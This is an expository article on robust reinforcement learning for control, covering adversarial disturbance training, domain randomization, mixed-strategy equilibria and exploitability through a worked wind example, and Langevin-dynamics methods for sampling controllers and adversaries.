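# Mixed-strategy equilibria and adversary populations for robust control

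## Training a controller against a learned disturbance

Robust reinforcement learning methods train controllers to keep working when the world differs from the simulator in which they learned. For example, a robot may be heavier than its model, or a floor more slippery. One approach trains the controller alongside an adversary, a second program that disturbs the system as harmfully as it can within set limits. This is a two-player game, so concepts from game theory apply, including the mixed strategy, in which a player draws its way of playing at random from a probability distribution instead of committing to a single one. Early work mostly used one adversary, but a controller can overfit to a single opponent, so some later work trains against a distribution or a population of adversaries.

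### Policies, episodes and the objective

A *policy* is a rule that takes the current state of a system, such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot, and returns an action, such as the torques for its motors. Some policies return a single action, while others return a probability distribution from which the simulator draws one. In this field the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The *controller*, which papers also call the agent or protagonist, is the policy that learns the task.

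The controller learns in *episodes*. The simulator puts the robot in a starting pose, runs until the robot falls or time is up, and starts over. Every time step yields a reward, which in walking tasks comes mostly from forward speed. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Cost* is the negative of the return. The usual test beds are five simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Half-Cheetah, the four-legged Ant, and the Humanoid. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses all five in its experiments.

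The *adversary* is a second policy with its own weights. At each step both policies see the same state and choose their actions simultaneously, and the two actions together determine the reward and the next state. The controller receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write θ for the controller's weights, ω for the adversary's, and J(θ, ω) for the expected return when the two meet:

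$$J(\theta,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\right]$$

The training problem, in the notation of Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, is then

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\omega}\;J(\theta,\omega).$$

Reading from left to right, the controller's weights θ are set first, and the adversary then chooses the worst disturbance for those weights. A θ that solves the problem gives the best worst-case performance of any controller.

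### Two standard adversaries

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from an old observation in control theory that an error in the model acts like an extra force on the system. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were pushing back at its feet. A controller that withstands every force up to some limit should therefore withstand a range of modelling errors too, without anyone having to list them beforehand.

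Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) lets the adversary push on body parts that the designer picks for each robot. Hopper's adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot. Walker2d's pushes on both feet, and Half-Cheetah's pushes on both feet and the torso, so it chooses six numbers per step. The controller can only drive the joints. The designer also sets the maximum force. At zero force, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the robot from ever doing its task.

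The learned pushes make physical sense. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* increases the pole's existing tilt when the cart stands still. When the cart moves fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the pole falls unless the cart speeds up more. A push the other way would do less harm because the controller could brake. Against Hopper, the adversary pushes horizontally while the robot is in the air and upward during ground contact, which reduces the foot's grip.

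Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, placed the disturbance inside the controller's own action. The controller outputs an action a, the adversary outputs an action ā from the same range, and the robot executes the blend

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a .$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the adversary's strength, and at α = 0 the adversary has no effect. The formal name for the game with blended actions is the Noisy Action Robust MDP, or NR-MDP. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard formal model of a control task. A plainer name for the game is the *noisy-action game*. Tessler and colleagues also define a probabilistic variant, in which the adversary's action completely replaces the controller's with probability α. They compare this variant to a sudden shove, and the blend to a steady force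 such as extra weight.

The noisy-action game is attractive because the designer chooses one number and doesn't need a list of body parts. But the adversary can act only through the motors, so it cannot imitate changes in the robot or its surroundings whose effects can't be reproduced by altering the robot's actions. Large shifts in mass or friction may well be among these changes.

Implementations differ in ways that matter when comparing results. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) adds the adversary's action to the controller's instead of blending the two. It first clips the controller's action to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25. Clipping the sum instead would have let the controller cancel the adversary by holding its own action at the limit.

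### Alternating gradient training

In principle one could cut the states and actions into a finite grid and solve the game exactly, but the work grows exponentially with the number of actions. Researchers instead train the two networks in turns:

1. Freeze the adversary, run some episodes, and move the controller's weights in the direction that raises the return: θ ← θ + η ∇θ J(θ, ω), where η is the step size.
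2. Freeze the controller, run more episodes, and move the adversary's weights the opposite way: ω ← ω − η ∇ω J(θ, ω).
3. Repeat.

RARL makes several updates in each phase before switching. Pinto and colleagues ran 500 rounds on the locomotion tasks and trained 50 controllers per task from different random starting points. On Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated swimmer, these controllers earned a higher average return than ordinarily trained ones, even with no adversary present. On the first three, which are legged robots, they were also more robust when the experimenters changed the torso's mass or the friction. Later work found single adversaries much less dependable than in these experiments.

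Tessler and colleagues make N controller updates for each adversary update, and tried values of N from 2 to 20. They prove that an idealized version of their algorithm, with exact computation, converges for the probabilistic variant. The proof does not extend to the noisy-action game, because the corresponding step there requires solving a small max-min problem in every state, which a single gradient step does not do. They describe their neural-network version as a heuristic, and its behaviour on Hopper supports that description. The probabilistic variant's performance varied with α in an orderly way and was best between 0.1 and 0.15, while in the noisy-action game slight changes of settings could radically alter the results. They chose α = 0.1 for both, a value that Kamalaruban and colleagues later adopted.

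### Domain randomization

Domain randomization does without an adversary. The designer decides which properties of the simulator are uncertain and gives each a range, and the simulator draws fresh values from those ranges for every episode. If ξ stands for the drawn values and P for the distribution they come from, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[J_{\xi}(\theta)\right],$$

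where J_ξ(θ) is the controller's expected return in the simulator with properties ξ. An average has taken the place of the minimum.

In an early success in vision, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector purely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They trained a controller to push a puck with a simulated robot arm and randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of its joints, the height of the table and the friction of the puck. The simulator drew most of these at the start of each episode and held them fixed until the end. The controller had a memory, so it could infer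 the properties of the arm and puck from the first few moments. It then pushed a real puck with a real arm without any training on the hardware.

The choice between randomization and a learned adversary depends partly on what the designer knows. Randomization needs a list of uncertain properties and a sensible range for each. Vinitsky and colleagues multiply Hopper's mass and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and Half-Cheetah's friction by factors between 0.1 and 0.9. Pinto and colleagues consider a complete list infeasible, which is much of their argument for using an adversary. The two approaches also have different objectives. Randomization maximizes average performance, so the controller can do worse in part of the range in exchange for gains elsewhere. Training against an adversary instead maximizes worst-case performance, which guards against the most harmful disturbance, however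 unlikely it is.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A *pure strategy* is one fixed policy, even if that policy draws its actions at random. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy from it before the episode and keeps that policy to the end. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) train this way in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, drawing one opponent policy per episode.

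An adversary plays a mixed strategy when it chooses its policy at random, not when it chooses each action at random. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the adversary flips a coin at every step to decide whether the wind comes from the north or the south, the gusts largely cancel over the episode, and the robot can learn to rely on that. If the adversary flips the coin once, before the start, the robot faces a steady wind from one side and can't know beforehand which side it will be.

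With p for the controller's distribution over θ and q for the adversary's over ω, the expected return of a pair of mixed strategies is

$$f(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q}\left[J(\theta,\omega)\right].$$

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. With the opponent fixed, the player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for the best response, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. The player never needs a mixture of policies to respond optimally, because a mixture's return is an average over its members, and the best member does at least as well as the average.

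An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. For mixed strategies p* and q* this means that

$$f(p,q^*)\;\le\;f(p^*,q^*)\;\le\;f(p^*,q)\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ and } q.$$

The right-hand inequality means that if the controller plays p*, no adversary within the limits can push the expected return below f(p*, q*). This robustness guarantee holds on average over draws from p*, so it need not hold for any single policy in the mixture.

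An equilibrium in which both strategies are pure is called a pure equilibrium, and a game need not have one. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, cite Glicksberg's 1952 theorem that a mixed equilibrium always exists if the players choose from closed and bounded sets and the payoff varies continuously with their choices. The order of max and min can also matter. Tessler and colleagues construct a noisy-action game in which the two orders give different values when policies are restricted to deterministic ones, whereas Pinto and colleagues assume that both orders give the same value.

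Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so one needs a measure of the distance. *Exploitability* is the total that both players could gain by switching to best responses. The controller could gain max f(θ, q) − f(p, q), and the adversary could gain f(p, q) − min f(p, ω). In the sum the middle terms cancel:

$$\text{exploitability}(p,q)=\max_{\theta}f(\theta,q)-\min_{\omega}f(p,\omega).$$

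Neither gain can be negative, so the total is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The same quantity goes by several names. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call it the Nikaidô–Isoda error, *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2022) adds the name duality gap, and the paper on the game-playing library *OpenSpiel* (2019) uses NashConv. *OpenSpiel* uses exploitability to mean the total divided by the number of players. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, so their figures are half what the formula above gives. For neural-network policies, nobody can compute the true best response, and a learned one that falls short of it makes the exploitability look smaller than it is.

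### The wind example

A game with a single step is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The controller picks a number u, and the adversary picks a wind w between −1 and 1. Neither sees the other's choice. The controller then pays the cost

$$(u+w)^2,$$

which it tries to make small and the adversary tries to make large. The number u acts as a counterforce, and the cost is zero when it cancels the wind exactly. A u outside the range from −1 to 1 never helps, since moving it back to the nearer end of the range cannot raise the cost. With only one step and no state to observe, a pure strategy is simply a number. Tessler and colleagues use nearly the same game in a proof, with the roles reversed: there the controller tries to make the square large.

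For the two strongest winds and three choices of u, the costs are:

| Controller's choice | Wind w = +1 | Wind w = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 0 | 4 |
| u = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u = +1 | 4 | 0 |

The table also provides a check on the definition of exploitability. When u = +1 and w = +1, the controller's cost is 4. Switching to u = −1 would reduce that cost to 0, a gain of 4. The adversary cannot gain by switching, because 4 is already the highest cost it can cause against u = +1. The exploitability of the pair is therefore 4, or 2 in papers that divide by the number of players.

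## Why a single adversary can fail and what a mixture changes

### Solving the wind example

Suppose the controller has to announce u before the wind chooses. The wind then blows in whichever direction u already leans, and the controller pays

$$\max_{w\in[-1,1]}(u+w)^2=(|u|+1)^2 .$$

This is smallest at u = 0, where it equals 1, so 1 is the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee. If the wind has to announce w first, the controller picks u = −w and pays nothing. The two orders of play therefore give different values:

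$$\max_w\min_u\,(u+w)^2=0\;<\;1=\min_u\max_w\,(u+w)^2 .$$

A pure equilibrium would require the two numbers to be equal, so this game has none. For any pair of pure strategies, one player can gain by switching. If u and w don't cancel, the controller gains by switching to u = −w. If they do, the cost is 0 and the wind gains by switching to the extreme with the same sign as u, or to either extreme if u = 0.

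Now let the wind draw w from a distribution with mean m. The expected cost splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(u+w)^2\right]=(u+m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

The controller can influence only (u + m)², and it removes that term by playing u = −m. The variance of the wind remains, so the wind should pick the distribution with the largest variance. Between −1 and 1, that is +1 or −1 with equal odds, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The controller therefore plays u = 0 and incurs an average cost of 1. Against u = 0, the wind can cause a cost of w², which never exceeds 1, so the wind can't gain by changing either, and these two strategies form the mixed equilibrium.

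Only the wind has to randomize. If the controller also randomized, with average ū, its expected cost against any wind w would be (ū + w)² + Var(u), so its randomness could only increase the cost. More generally, if the cost is convex in u for every choice the adversary can make, the cost of an average action is never more than the average of the costs, and the controller can replace a random action with its average without doing worse. The wind, by contrast, maximizes a convex function, which is largest at the ends of its range. In linear-quadratic games, which penalize the disturbance for its own energy, a high enough penalty makes the cost concave in the disturbance and gives a saddle point in pure strategies.

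### How training goes wrong

A controller that trains only against w = +1 learns u = −1, which gives a cost of 0. The same action gives a cost of 4 when the wind reverses and 1 in still air, where u = 0 would give 0. The cost in still air matters because a robot usually works without an adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a walking robot that has learned to push against an adversary's wind keeps pushing after the adversary is gone, and may become unstable.

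More training does not help if each player simply best-responds to the other:

1. The wind switches to −1, and the cost jumps to 4.
2. The controller switches to u = +1, and the cost falls to 0.
3. The wind switches back to +1, and the cost is 4 again.
4. The controller returns to u = −1, where it began.

The cost alternates between 0 and 4 and never settles at 1. Whenever training stops, the controller is at −1 or +1, where its worst-case cost is 4.

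Small gradient steps can fail in another way. Suppose training starts at u = 0 with a light wind of w = 0.1. The wind's updates increase w to raise the cost, and the controller's updates decrease u to offset the wind. Eventually w reaches its limit of 1 while u continues towards −1. At that point, the cost and its slope in w, 2(u + w), are both 0, so gradient steps no longer change w. Training appears to have converged, but a jump to w = −1 would raise the cost to 4, so the exploitability is 4.

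The same problem arises in security. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that an agent gains little from being robust to one particular attack. An attacker could lie about its method to bait the agent into a policy the attacker can benefit from, and a defender who patches the policy after every new attack never finishes. The paper therefore requires robustness to the worst possible attack. In the wind example, that means solving the problem in which the controller commits first.

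### The exact solution needs no mixture

The controller-first problem has a pure solution, u = 0, so the max-min objective with one adversary does not cause the failure here. In that objective, the adversary chooses again for every candidate controller, and a method that actually did this would find u = 0 without a mixture.

In the wind example, such a method finds the worst wind for the current u, moves u a small step to reduce the cost, and repeats. At u = 0.1 the worst wind is +1 and the slope of the cost in u is 2.2, so u moves down. At u = −0.1 the worst wind is −1 and the slope is −2.2, so u moves up. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, u settles at 0. Alternating training differs because the controller may change a lot before the wind is updated.

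*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* takes this direct route. A POMDP is a control task in which the controller sees only part of the state, and here it also doesn't know which of many models is the true one. Formal verification finds the worst model for the current policy, and a gradient step then improves the policy on that model. The resulting policies were more robust than various baselines and did better on models outside the training set. The method handled sets of more than a hundred thousand models, but it depends on being able to compute the worst case. For a neural-network adversary that pushes a simulated robot, finding the worst case takes a long reinforcement learning run that may not succeed.

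Giving the adversary more updates is an approximation that takes little computation, but it may hurt performance. When Tessler and colleagues reversed their usual ratio so that the adversary made more updates than the controller, performance fell, even though their theory predicts no difference for the probabilistic variant of the game. One explanation they suggest is that the controller received fewer updates, because the total number of steps stayed the same. Another is that a better-trained adversary may have made the pair converge faster to a poor solution.

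With a mixture, the wind doesn't need to react to the controller. If the wind is fixed at +1 or −1 with equal odds, the controller's expected cost is u² + 1, which any ordinary learning method can minimize. The difficulty is then finding the right mixture. If the wind blows at +1 in 70% of episodes and at −1 in the rest, the controller learns u = −0.4, with a worst-case cost of 1.96. That is worse than the 1 achieved with equal odds but much better than the 4 that results from training on one wind.

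So the case for mixtures is mainly about training. Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that sampling from mixed strategies makes training more stable, but they leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal. Vinitsky and colleagues go further, arguing that if a deterministic adversary outputs the push ā in some state, the controller can rely on never facing −ā there, even though −ā is within the adversary's limits. This is correct for a fixed adversary, but it is not an objection to the max-min objective, where the adversary would switch to −ā as soon as the controller relied on ā.

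### Noise at every step or one draw per episode

The difference between a fresh draw at every step and one draw per episode can be large. Let a wind push a robot one unit north or south at each of 100 steps, and let the robot do nothing about it. Its final displacement is the sum of the pushes, and the mean squared displacement is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{100}w_t\Big)^2\right]=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[w_t^2\right]+\sum_{s\neq t}\mathbb{E}\left[w_s w_t\right].$$

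The squared terms add up to 100 in both cases. If a fair coin flip sets the wind's direction at every step, the cross terms average to zero and the total averages 100, for a typical drift of 10 units. If a single flip sets the direction for the whole episode, all 9,900 cross terms equal 1 and the total is 10,000, so every episode ends exactly 100 units from the start.

At any single step the two winds look the same, since each blows north half the time. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) proves that such single-variable statistics cannot determine how hard a disturbance is for a fixed controller. The proof uses two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits always agree under the first distribution and always differ under the second. A controller that sees the first bit and guesses that the second bit is the same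 is therefore always right under the first distribution and always wrong under the second.

In continuous control, a stochastic policy is usually Gaussian. The network outputs a mean action for the current state, and the simulator adds random noise around it. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that such a policy doesn't give a robot useful practice with steady winds, because the controller learns to cancel the mean when the noise is small and learns that the gusts average out when it is large.

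### Kuhn's theorem and the role of memory

A single policy can sometimes reproduce a mixture by randomizing as it acts. Such a policy is a *behaviour strategy*, which makes a fresh random choice at each decision, whereas a mixed strategy draws a complete plan beforehand. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a finite game, if a player has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen and done, then every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The two lead to each outcome with the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

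At each decision, the player calculates the probability that the mixed strategy would choose each action, given everything the player has seen and done so far, and then draws an action with those probabilities. The steady wind therefore picks its direction with a fair coin at step 1 and repeats that direction with probability 1 at every later step.

Conversely, a player who plans to toss coins during the game can toss them all in advance, which turns the behaviour strategy into a mixed one. A proof in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses this to treat every adversary that randomizes as a mixture of deterministic ones. It can then apply von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the order of max and min makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies. The proof starts from an agent that knows the adversary's distribution and has limited regret, the shortfall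 from the best possible play. The theorem then yields a single randomized agent whose regret exceeds that limit by at most 1 against any adversary.

Standard adversary networks lack the recall that Kuhn's theorem requires. They map only the current state to an action, so at step 50 the adversary has no record of which way the wind blew at step 1. Sometimes the current state reveals this, as when a robot far to the north shows that the wind has been blowing north. When it doesn't, a distribution over memoryless policies can produce disturbances that no single memoryless policy can.

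Memory also lets a controller learn and cancel a steady wind. Suppose the wind example runs for 100 steps, with a cost of (u + w)² at each, and the controller observes the wind's push after every step. If the adversary draws the wind's direction only once, a controller without memory has an average total cost of at least 100. A controller with memory can play u = 0 at the first step, at a cost of 1, and cancel the wind exactly from then on, for a total of 1. If the adversary redraws the direction at every step, memory doesn't help and the total is 100 again. An adversary that faces a controller with memory should therefore redraw, even though the steady wind did a hundred times more damage to the uncorrected robot, measured by squared drift.

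*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for attacks that leave the agent with only a partial view. The best defence generally depends on the history, and the attacker's best response then does too. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), the adversary corrupts the agent's observations but applies no force. The paper's numerical examples show that memory changes both the optimal policies and how much damage the adversary can do. A controller with memory that trains against a population can identify its opponent in the opening steps and respond accordingly, but it may learn to recognize only the opponents it trained with.

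### A minimax theorem for hidden conditions

Ahuja studies an adversary whose only move is a draw before the episode. It chooses a distribution ρ over hidden conditions z, such as an unknown fault in a machine. The simulator draws one z, which then stays fixed, and the controller acts without seeing it. Let L(π, z) be the expected loss of a deterministic policy π under condition z, where π may use everything the controller has observed and done. If the controller draws π from a distribution μ, the expected loss is

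$$V(\mu,\rho)=\sum_{\pi}\sum_{z}\mu(\pi)\,\rho(z)\,L(\pi,z),$$

and the theorem states that

$$\min_{\mu}\max_{\rho}V(\mu,\rho)=\max_{\rho}\min_{\mu}V(\mu,\rho).$$

The theorem requires a finite horizon and finite sets of actions, observations and hidden conditions. The adversary's allowed distributions must form a polytope, meaning the set of all mixtures of a finite list of distributions. The controller then has finitely many deterministic policies, though usually very many. The polytope has finitely many corners, and V is linear in μ and in ρ separately. The game is therefore a finite matrix game, and von Neumann's theorem completes the proof. Ahuja describes the novelty as narrow, since minimax theorems for finite games are old.

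Against a fixed controller, the adversary always has a best response at a corner of the polytope. If every distribution over conditions is allowed, that corner is a single condition. A tester then needs only one condition to show a given controller's worst case, but the adversary may need a mixture to keep the controller from adapting. By Kuhn's theorem, the controller can replace its mixture with a single policy that has full memory and randomizes as it acts.

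The experiments use the game Battleship, in which the hidden condition is the layout of the ships and the loss is the number of shots needed to sink them all. Ahuja trained controllers in three ways and tested each on uniformly random layouts and on layouts with the ships spread apart. The results are averages over three training runs:

| Training layouts | Shots, uniform layouts | Shots, spread layouts | Gap |
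|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 90.00 | 100.33 | 10.33 |
| Fixed mixture | 91.33 | 94.47 | 3.13 |
| Alternating blocks | 93.33 | 84.44 | −8.89 |

The fixed mixture narrowed the gap but did slightly worse on uniform layouts. Alternating between blocks of uniform and spread layouts produced a controller that specialized in spread layouts and did worst on uniform ones. There are two reasons for some caution about these results. For uniform-only training on spread layouts, Ahuja gives an overall mean of 100.33 but a mean of 100.00 for the worst tenth of episodes, which is impossible if both figures come from the same episodes. The strongest scripted players were also much better than the learned controllers.

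Ahuja then replaced the scripted layouts with a learned adversary. A true best response can never be easier for the controller than uniform layouts, because the adversary could have chosen those. Yet in four of nine training rounds, the learned adversary's layouts were easier. Training the adversary for 200,000 steps instead of 50,000 changed one such case from 1.42 shots easier to 0.10 shots harder. This is a single run, but it suggests a learned adversary can be too weak to produce the worst case the theory assumes.

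### Glicksberg's theorem

Robots apply forces on a continuous scale, so both players have infinitely many pure strategies and von Neumann's theorem does not apply. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium if the payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which for finite lists of numbers means closed and bounded. The wind example meets both conditions.

Without compactness, an equilibrium may not exist. In the game where each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium even in mixed strategies, because either player can always gain by naming larger numbers. For neural networks, the theorem applies if the designer bounds the weights and the return varies continuously with them. Hard contacts in a simulator can break continuity, since a tiny change in a step may decide whether a foot catches on an edge. The theorem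 also gives no method for finding the equilibrium and no limit on the number of policies in the mixture, although two are enough for the wind.

Tessler and colleagues prove a related result for games with many steps. They assume finitely many states, compact action sets, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the actions. An equilibrium then exists in which each player draws an action at every step from a distribution that depends only on the current state.

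This result weakens one argument for populations. If both players see the full state and can use any distribution over actions, randomness at each step is enough for an equilibrium, and neither player needs to draw a policy for the whole episode. Populations are useful because these assumptions don't hold in practice. Policies are usually deterministic or Gaussian, gradient training does not reliably find the equilibrium, and many real errors, such as a wrong mass, persist and are hidden from the controller.

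### When the controller gains by randomizing

In the wind example the controller had no use for randomness. In the role-reversed version by Tessler and colleagues, randomness helps. The reward there is the square of the executed blend (1 − α)a + αb, which the controller wants far from zero and the adversary wants close to it. Both a and b lie between −1 and 1. For α up to 0.5, a deterministic controller that commits first can guarantee (1 − 2α)², because the adversary pushes back with full strength. If the controller instead plays a = +1 or a = −1 with equal odds, it receives

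$$\mathbb{E}\left[((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)^2\right]=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)^2 .$$

Randomizing raises the guarantee from 0.64 to 0.81 at the common setting α = 0.1, and from 0 to 0.25 at α = 0.5. The adversary can no longer predict which direction to push, so its best choice is not to push.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic variant of the game always has an optimal deterministic controller. In this variant, the robot executes either the controller's action or the adversary's at each step, so the two choices contribute separately to the expected return, and neither affects which action is best for the other.

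*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), by Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem, relates the value of randomizing to how uncertainty enters the model. In robust optimization, "nature" means whatever sets the unknown quantities. If nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for every state and action, the best controller can be deterministic. Suppose a robot must pick one of two doors. If nature may lock each door independently, it locks both, and choosing by coin toss doesn't help. If nature has only one lock, a fixed choice still fails in the worst case, but a coin toss gets the robot through half the time. Uncertainty that links the actions in one state can therefore make randomizing worthwhile. If it also links different states, as when the whole floor has one unknown friction value, the best controller may need memory as well, and computing it is intractable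 in general.

Whether randomizing helps also depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) first considers problems where the probabilities are known. A deterministic decision is then optimal if the risk measure and the set of available decisions are both convex, and also for risk measures under which mixing two gambles never beats the better of them. Several common measures, including some that penalize deviations from the average, fail the condition on mixing gambles, and randomizing can then help. The paper also considers problems where the probabilities are themselves uncertain. For every risk measure that is averse to this uncertainty and satisfies a mild continuity condition, it shows that there is a problem in which a random decision strictly beats all deterministic ones, though a particular control task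 need not be such a problem.

*"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty* (Wiesemann, 2017), a talk on the same research, includes an example with known probabilities. A firm chooses among five sites for a facility and scores each by its average profit minus a penalty for falling below that average. The best single site scores 0.53. A lottery that picks a safe site with 81% probability and a riskier one with 19% scores 0.69, even though the riskier site alone scores −1.13.

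*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) likewise finds that a randomized control policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one when the objective is risk-averse. But deterministic policies suffice for the conditional average value at risk, which averages over a fixed fraction of the worst outcomes, so a designer who uses that measure to protect against bad episodes doesn't need a randomized controller for that purpose.

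### What if nature can react?

Randomizing protects the controller only if nature cannot react to the draw. Delage and colleagues assume a random device that is independent of every uncertain factor, and an urn game in Wiesemann's talk shows why this assumption matters. The urn holds balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, loses a dollar if the next ball has that colour and wins a dollar otherwise. If the player's choice is fixed, the worst urn contains only that colour and the player is certain to lose. A player who names a colour at random loses with probability 1/K, whatever the urn contains. But if someone can fill the urn after hearing the colour, the random player is also certain to lose.

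The same applies to the controller that plays +1 or −1. If the adversary sees +1 and answers with −1, the reward at α = 0.1 falls from 0.81 back to 0.64, erasing the entire gain. This objection matters little for passive modelling errors, such as an unmodelled slippery floor, because they do not respond to the controller's random choice. It matters more against an opponent that watches the robot move. If the controller draws one policy for a whole episode, its early movements may reveal which one it drew. If it makes a fresh draw at every step, the opponent cannot use earlier draws to predict the next.

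Wiesemann also points out that after the draw, the decision maker has an incentive to abandon the result for the best deterministic choice. A firm that draws the site scoring −1.13 will want to move to the one scoring 0.53, and only a binding commitment preserves the value of the lottery. A company that installs one policy in a robot for years faces this problem too, because it draws only once. Its robot then has the worst-case performance of the policy it drew, not the average over the mixture. It makes sense for such a company to mix the adversaries during training and judge the single controller it will install by that controller's worst case.

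## Langevin dynamics: sampling controllers and adversaries

In the wind example, the adversary's equilibrium mixture consists of two equally likely winds. For a walking robot, nobody knows in advance which adversaries belong in the mixture or how often each should play. One approach searches directly over probability distributions on the networks' weights and represents each distribution by random samples. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) introduced it for a pair of networks in which one produces fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Kamalaruban and colleagues, including Hsieh and Cevher, adapted it to robust control as MixedNE-LD, short for "mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics".

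### A game over distributions

The return J(θ, ω) usually has many local peaks and valleys as a function of the weights. The expected return f(p, q) is simpler because it is linear in each player's distribution. If the controller draws its weights from one distribution 30% of the time and from another 70%, its expected return is the average of the two distributions' expected returns, weighted 30% and 70%. A player who searches over distributions therefore can't get stuck at a local optimum. However, a distribution over thousands of weights is infinite-dimensional, so no computer can store it in full.

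*Entropic mirror descent* is a standard method for games with finitely many pure strategies. Each player keeps a probability for every strategy. After each round, the player multiplies each probability by the exponential of that strategy's payoff times a learning rate λ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Hsieh and colleagues extend the rule to densities over continuous weights:

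$$p_{t+1}(\theta)\propto p_t(\theta)\,e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q_t}[J(\theta,\omega)]},\qquad q_{t+1}(\omega)\propto q_t(\omega)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_t}[J(\theta,\omega)]}.$$

Suppose the wind blows at +1 or −1 with equal probability while the controller plays u = 0.1. The wind's payoff is the cost, which is 1.21 for +1 and 0.81 for −1. With λ = 1, the odds of +1 against −1 rise by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5, so the new probabilities are 60% and 40%. A best response would put all the probability on +1 immediately.

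Hsieh and colleagues prove that if the players average their distributions over T rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With a variant called mirror-prox, which updates twice per round, the error shrinks as 1/T when the payoffs are exact and as 1/√T when they are noisy estimates.

The theorem has two limitations in games like the wind example. First, its bound grows with the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distributions, a measure of how far apart they are. The wind's equilibrium puts all its probability on two points, so its relative entropy from any smooth starting density is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Second, the theorem measures error only by the expected payoff. The pair u = 0 and w = +1 has a cost of exactly 1, the equilibrium value, so it counts as error-free. Yet the controller could cut that cost to 0 by switching to u = −1, so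 the exploitability is 1.

### From distributions to noisy gradient steps

If both players start from uniform distributions, applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$p_T(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_{s=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q_s}\left[J(\theta,\omega)\right]\Big),$$

and the adversary's density has the same form with a minus sign. A controller's probability thus grows exponentially with its total return against every mixture the adversary has played so far. Nobody can compute the constant that makes this density integrate to 1, but it is possible to sample from the density without knowing the constant.

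*Langevin dynamics* samples from a density proportional to exp(g(z)/τ) by climbing the gradient of g and adding Gaussian noise to each step:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k+\eta\,\nabla g(z_k)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\;\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The gradient pulls z towards the peaks of g, and the noise pushes it away from them. Over many small steps, the two effects balance, and z spends time near each point in proportion to exp(g/τ), where τ is the temperature. In *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, the gradient is estimated from a random batch of data, such as recorded steps of a robot. Both papers write the noise term as √(2η)·ε·ξ, where ε is the noise level, so the temperature is τ = ε².

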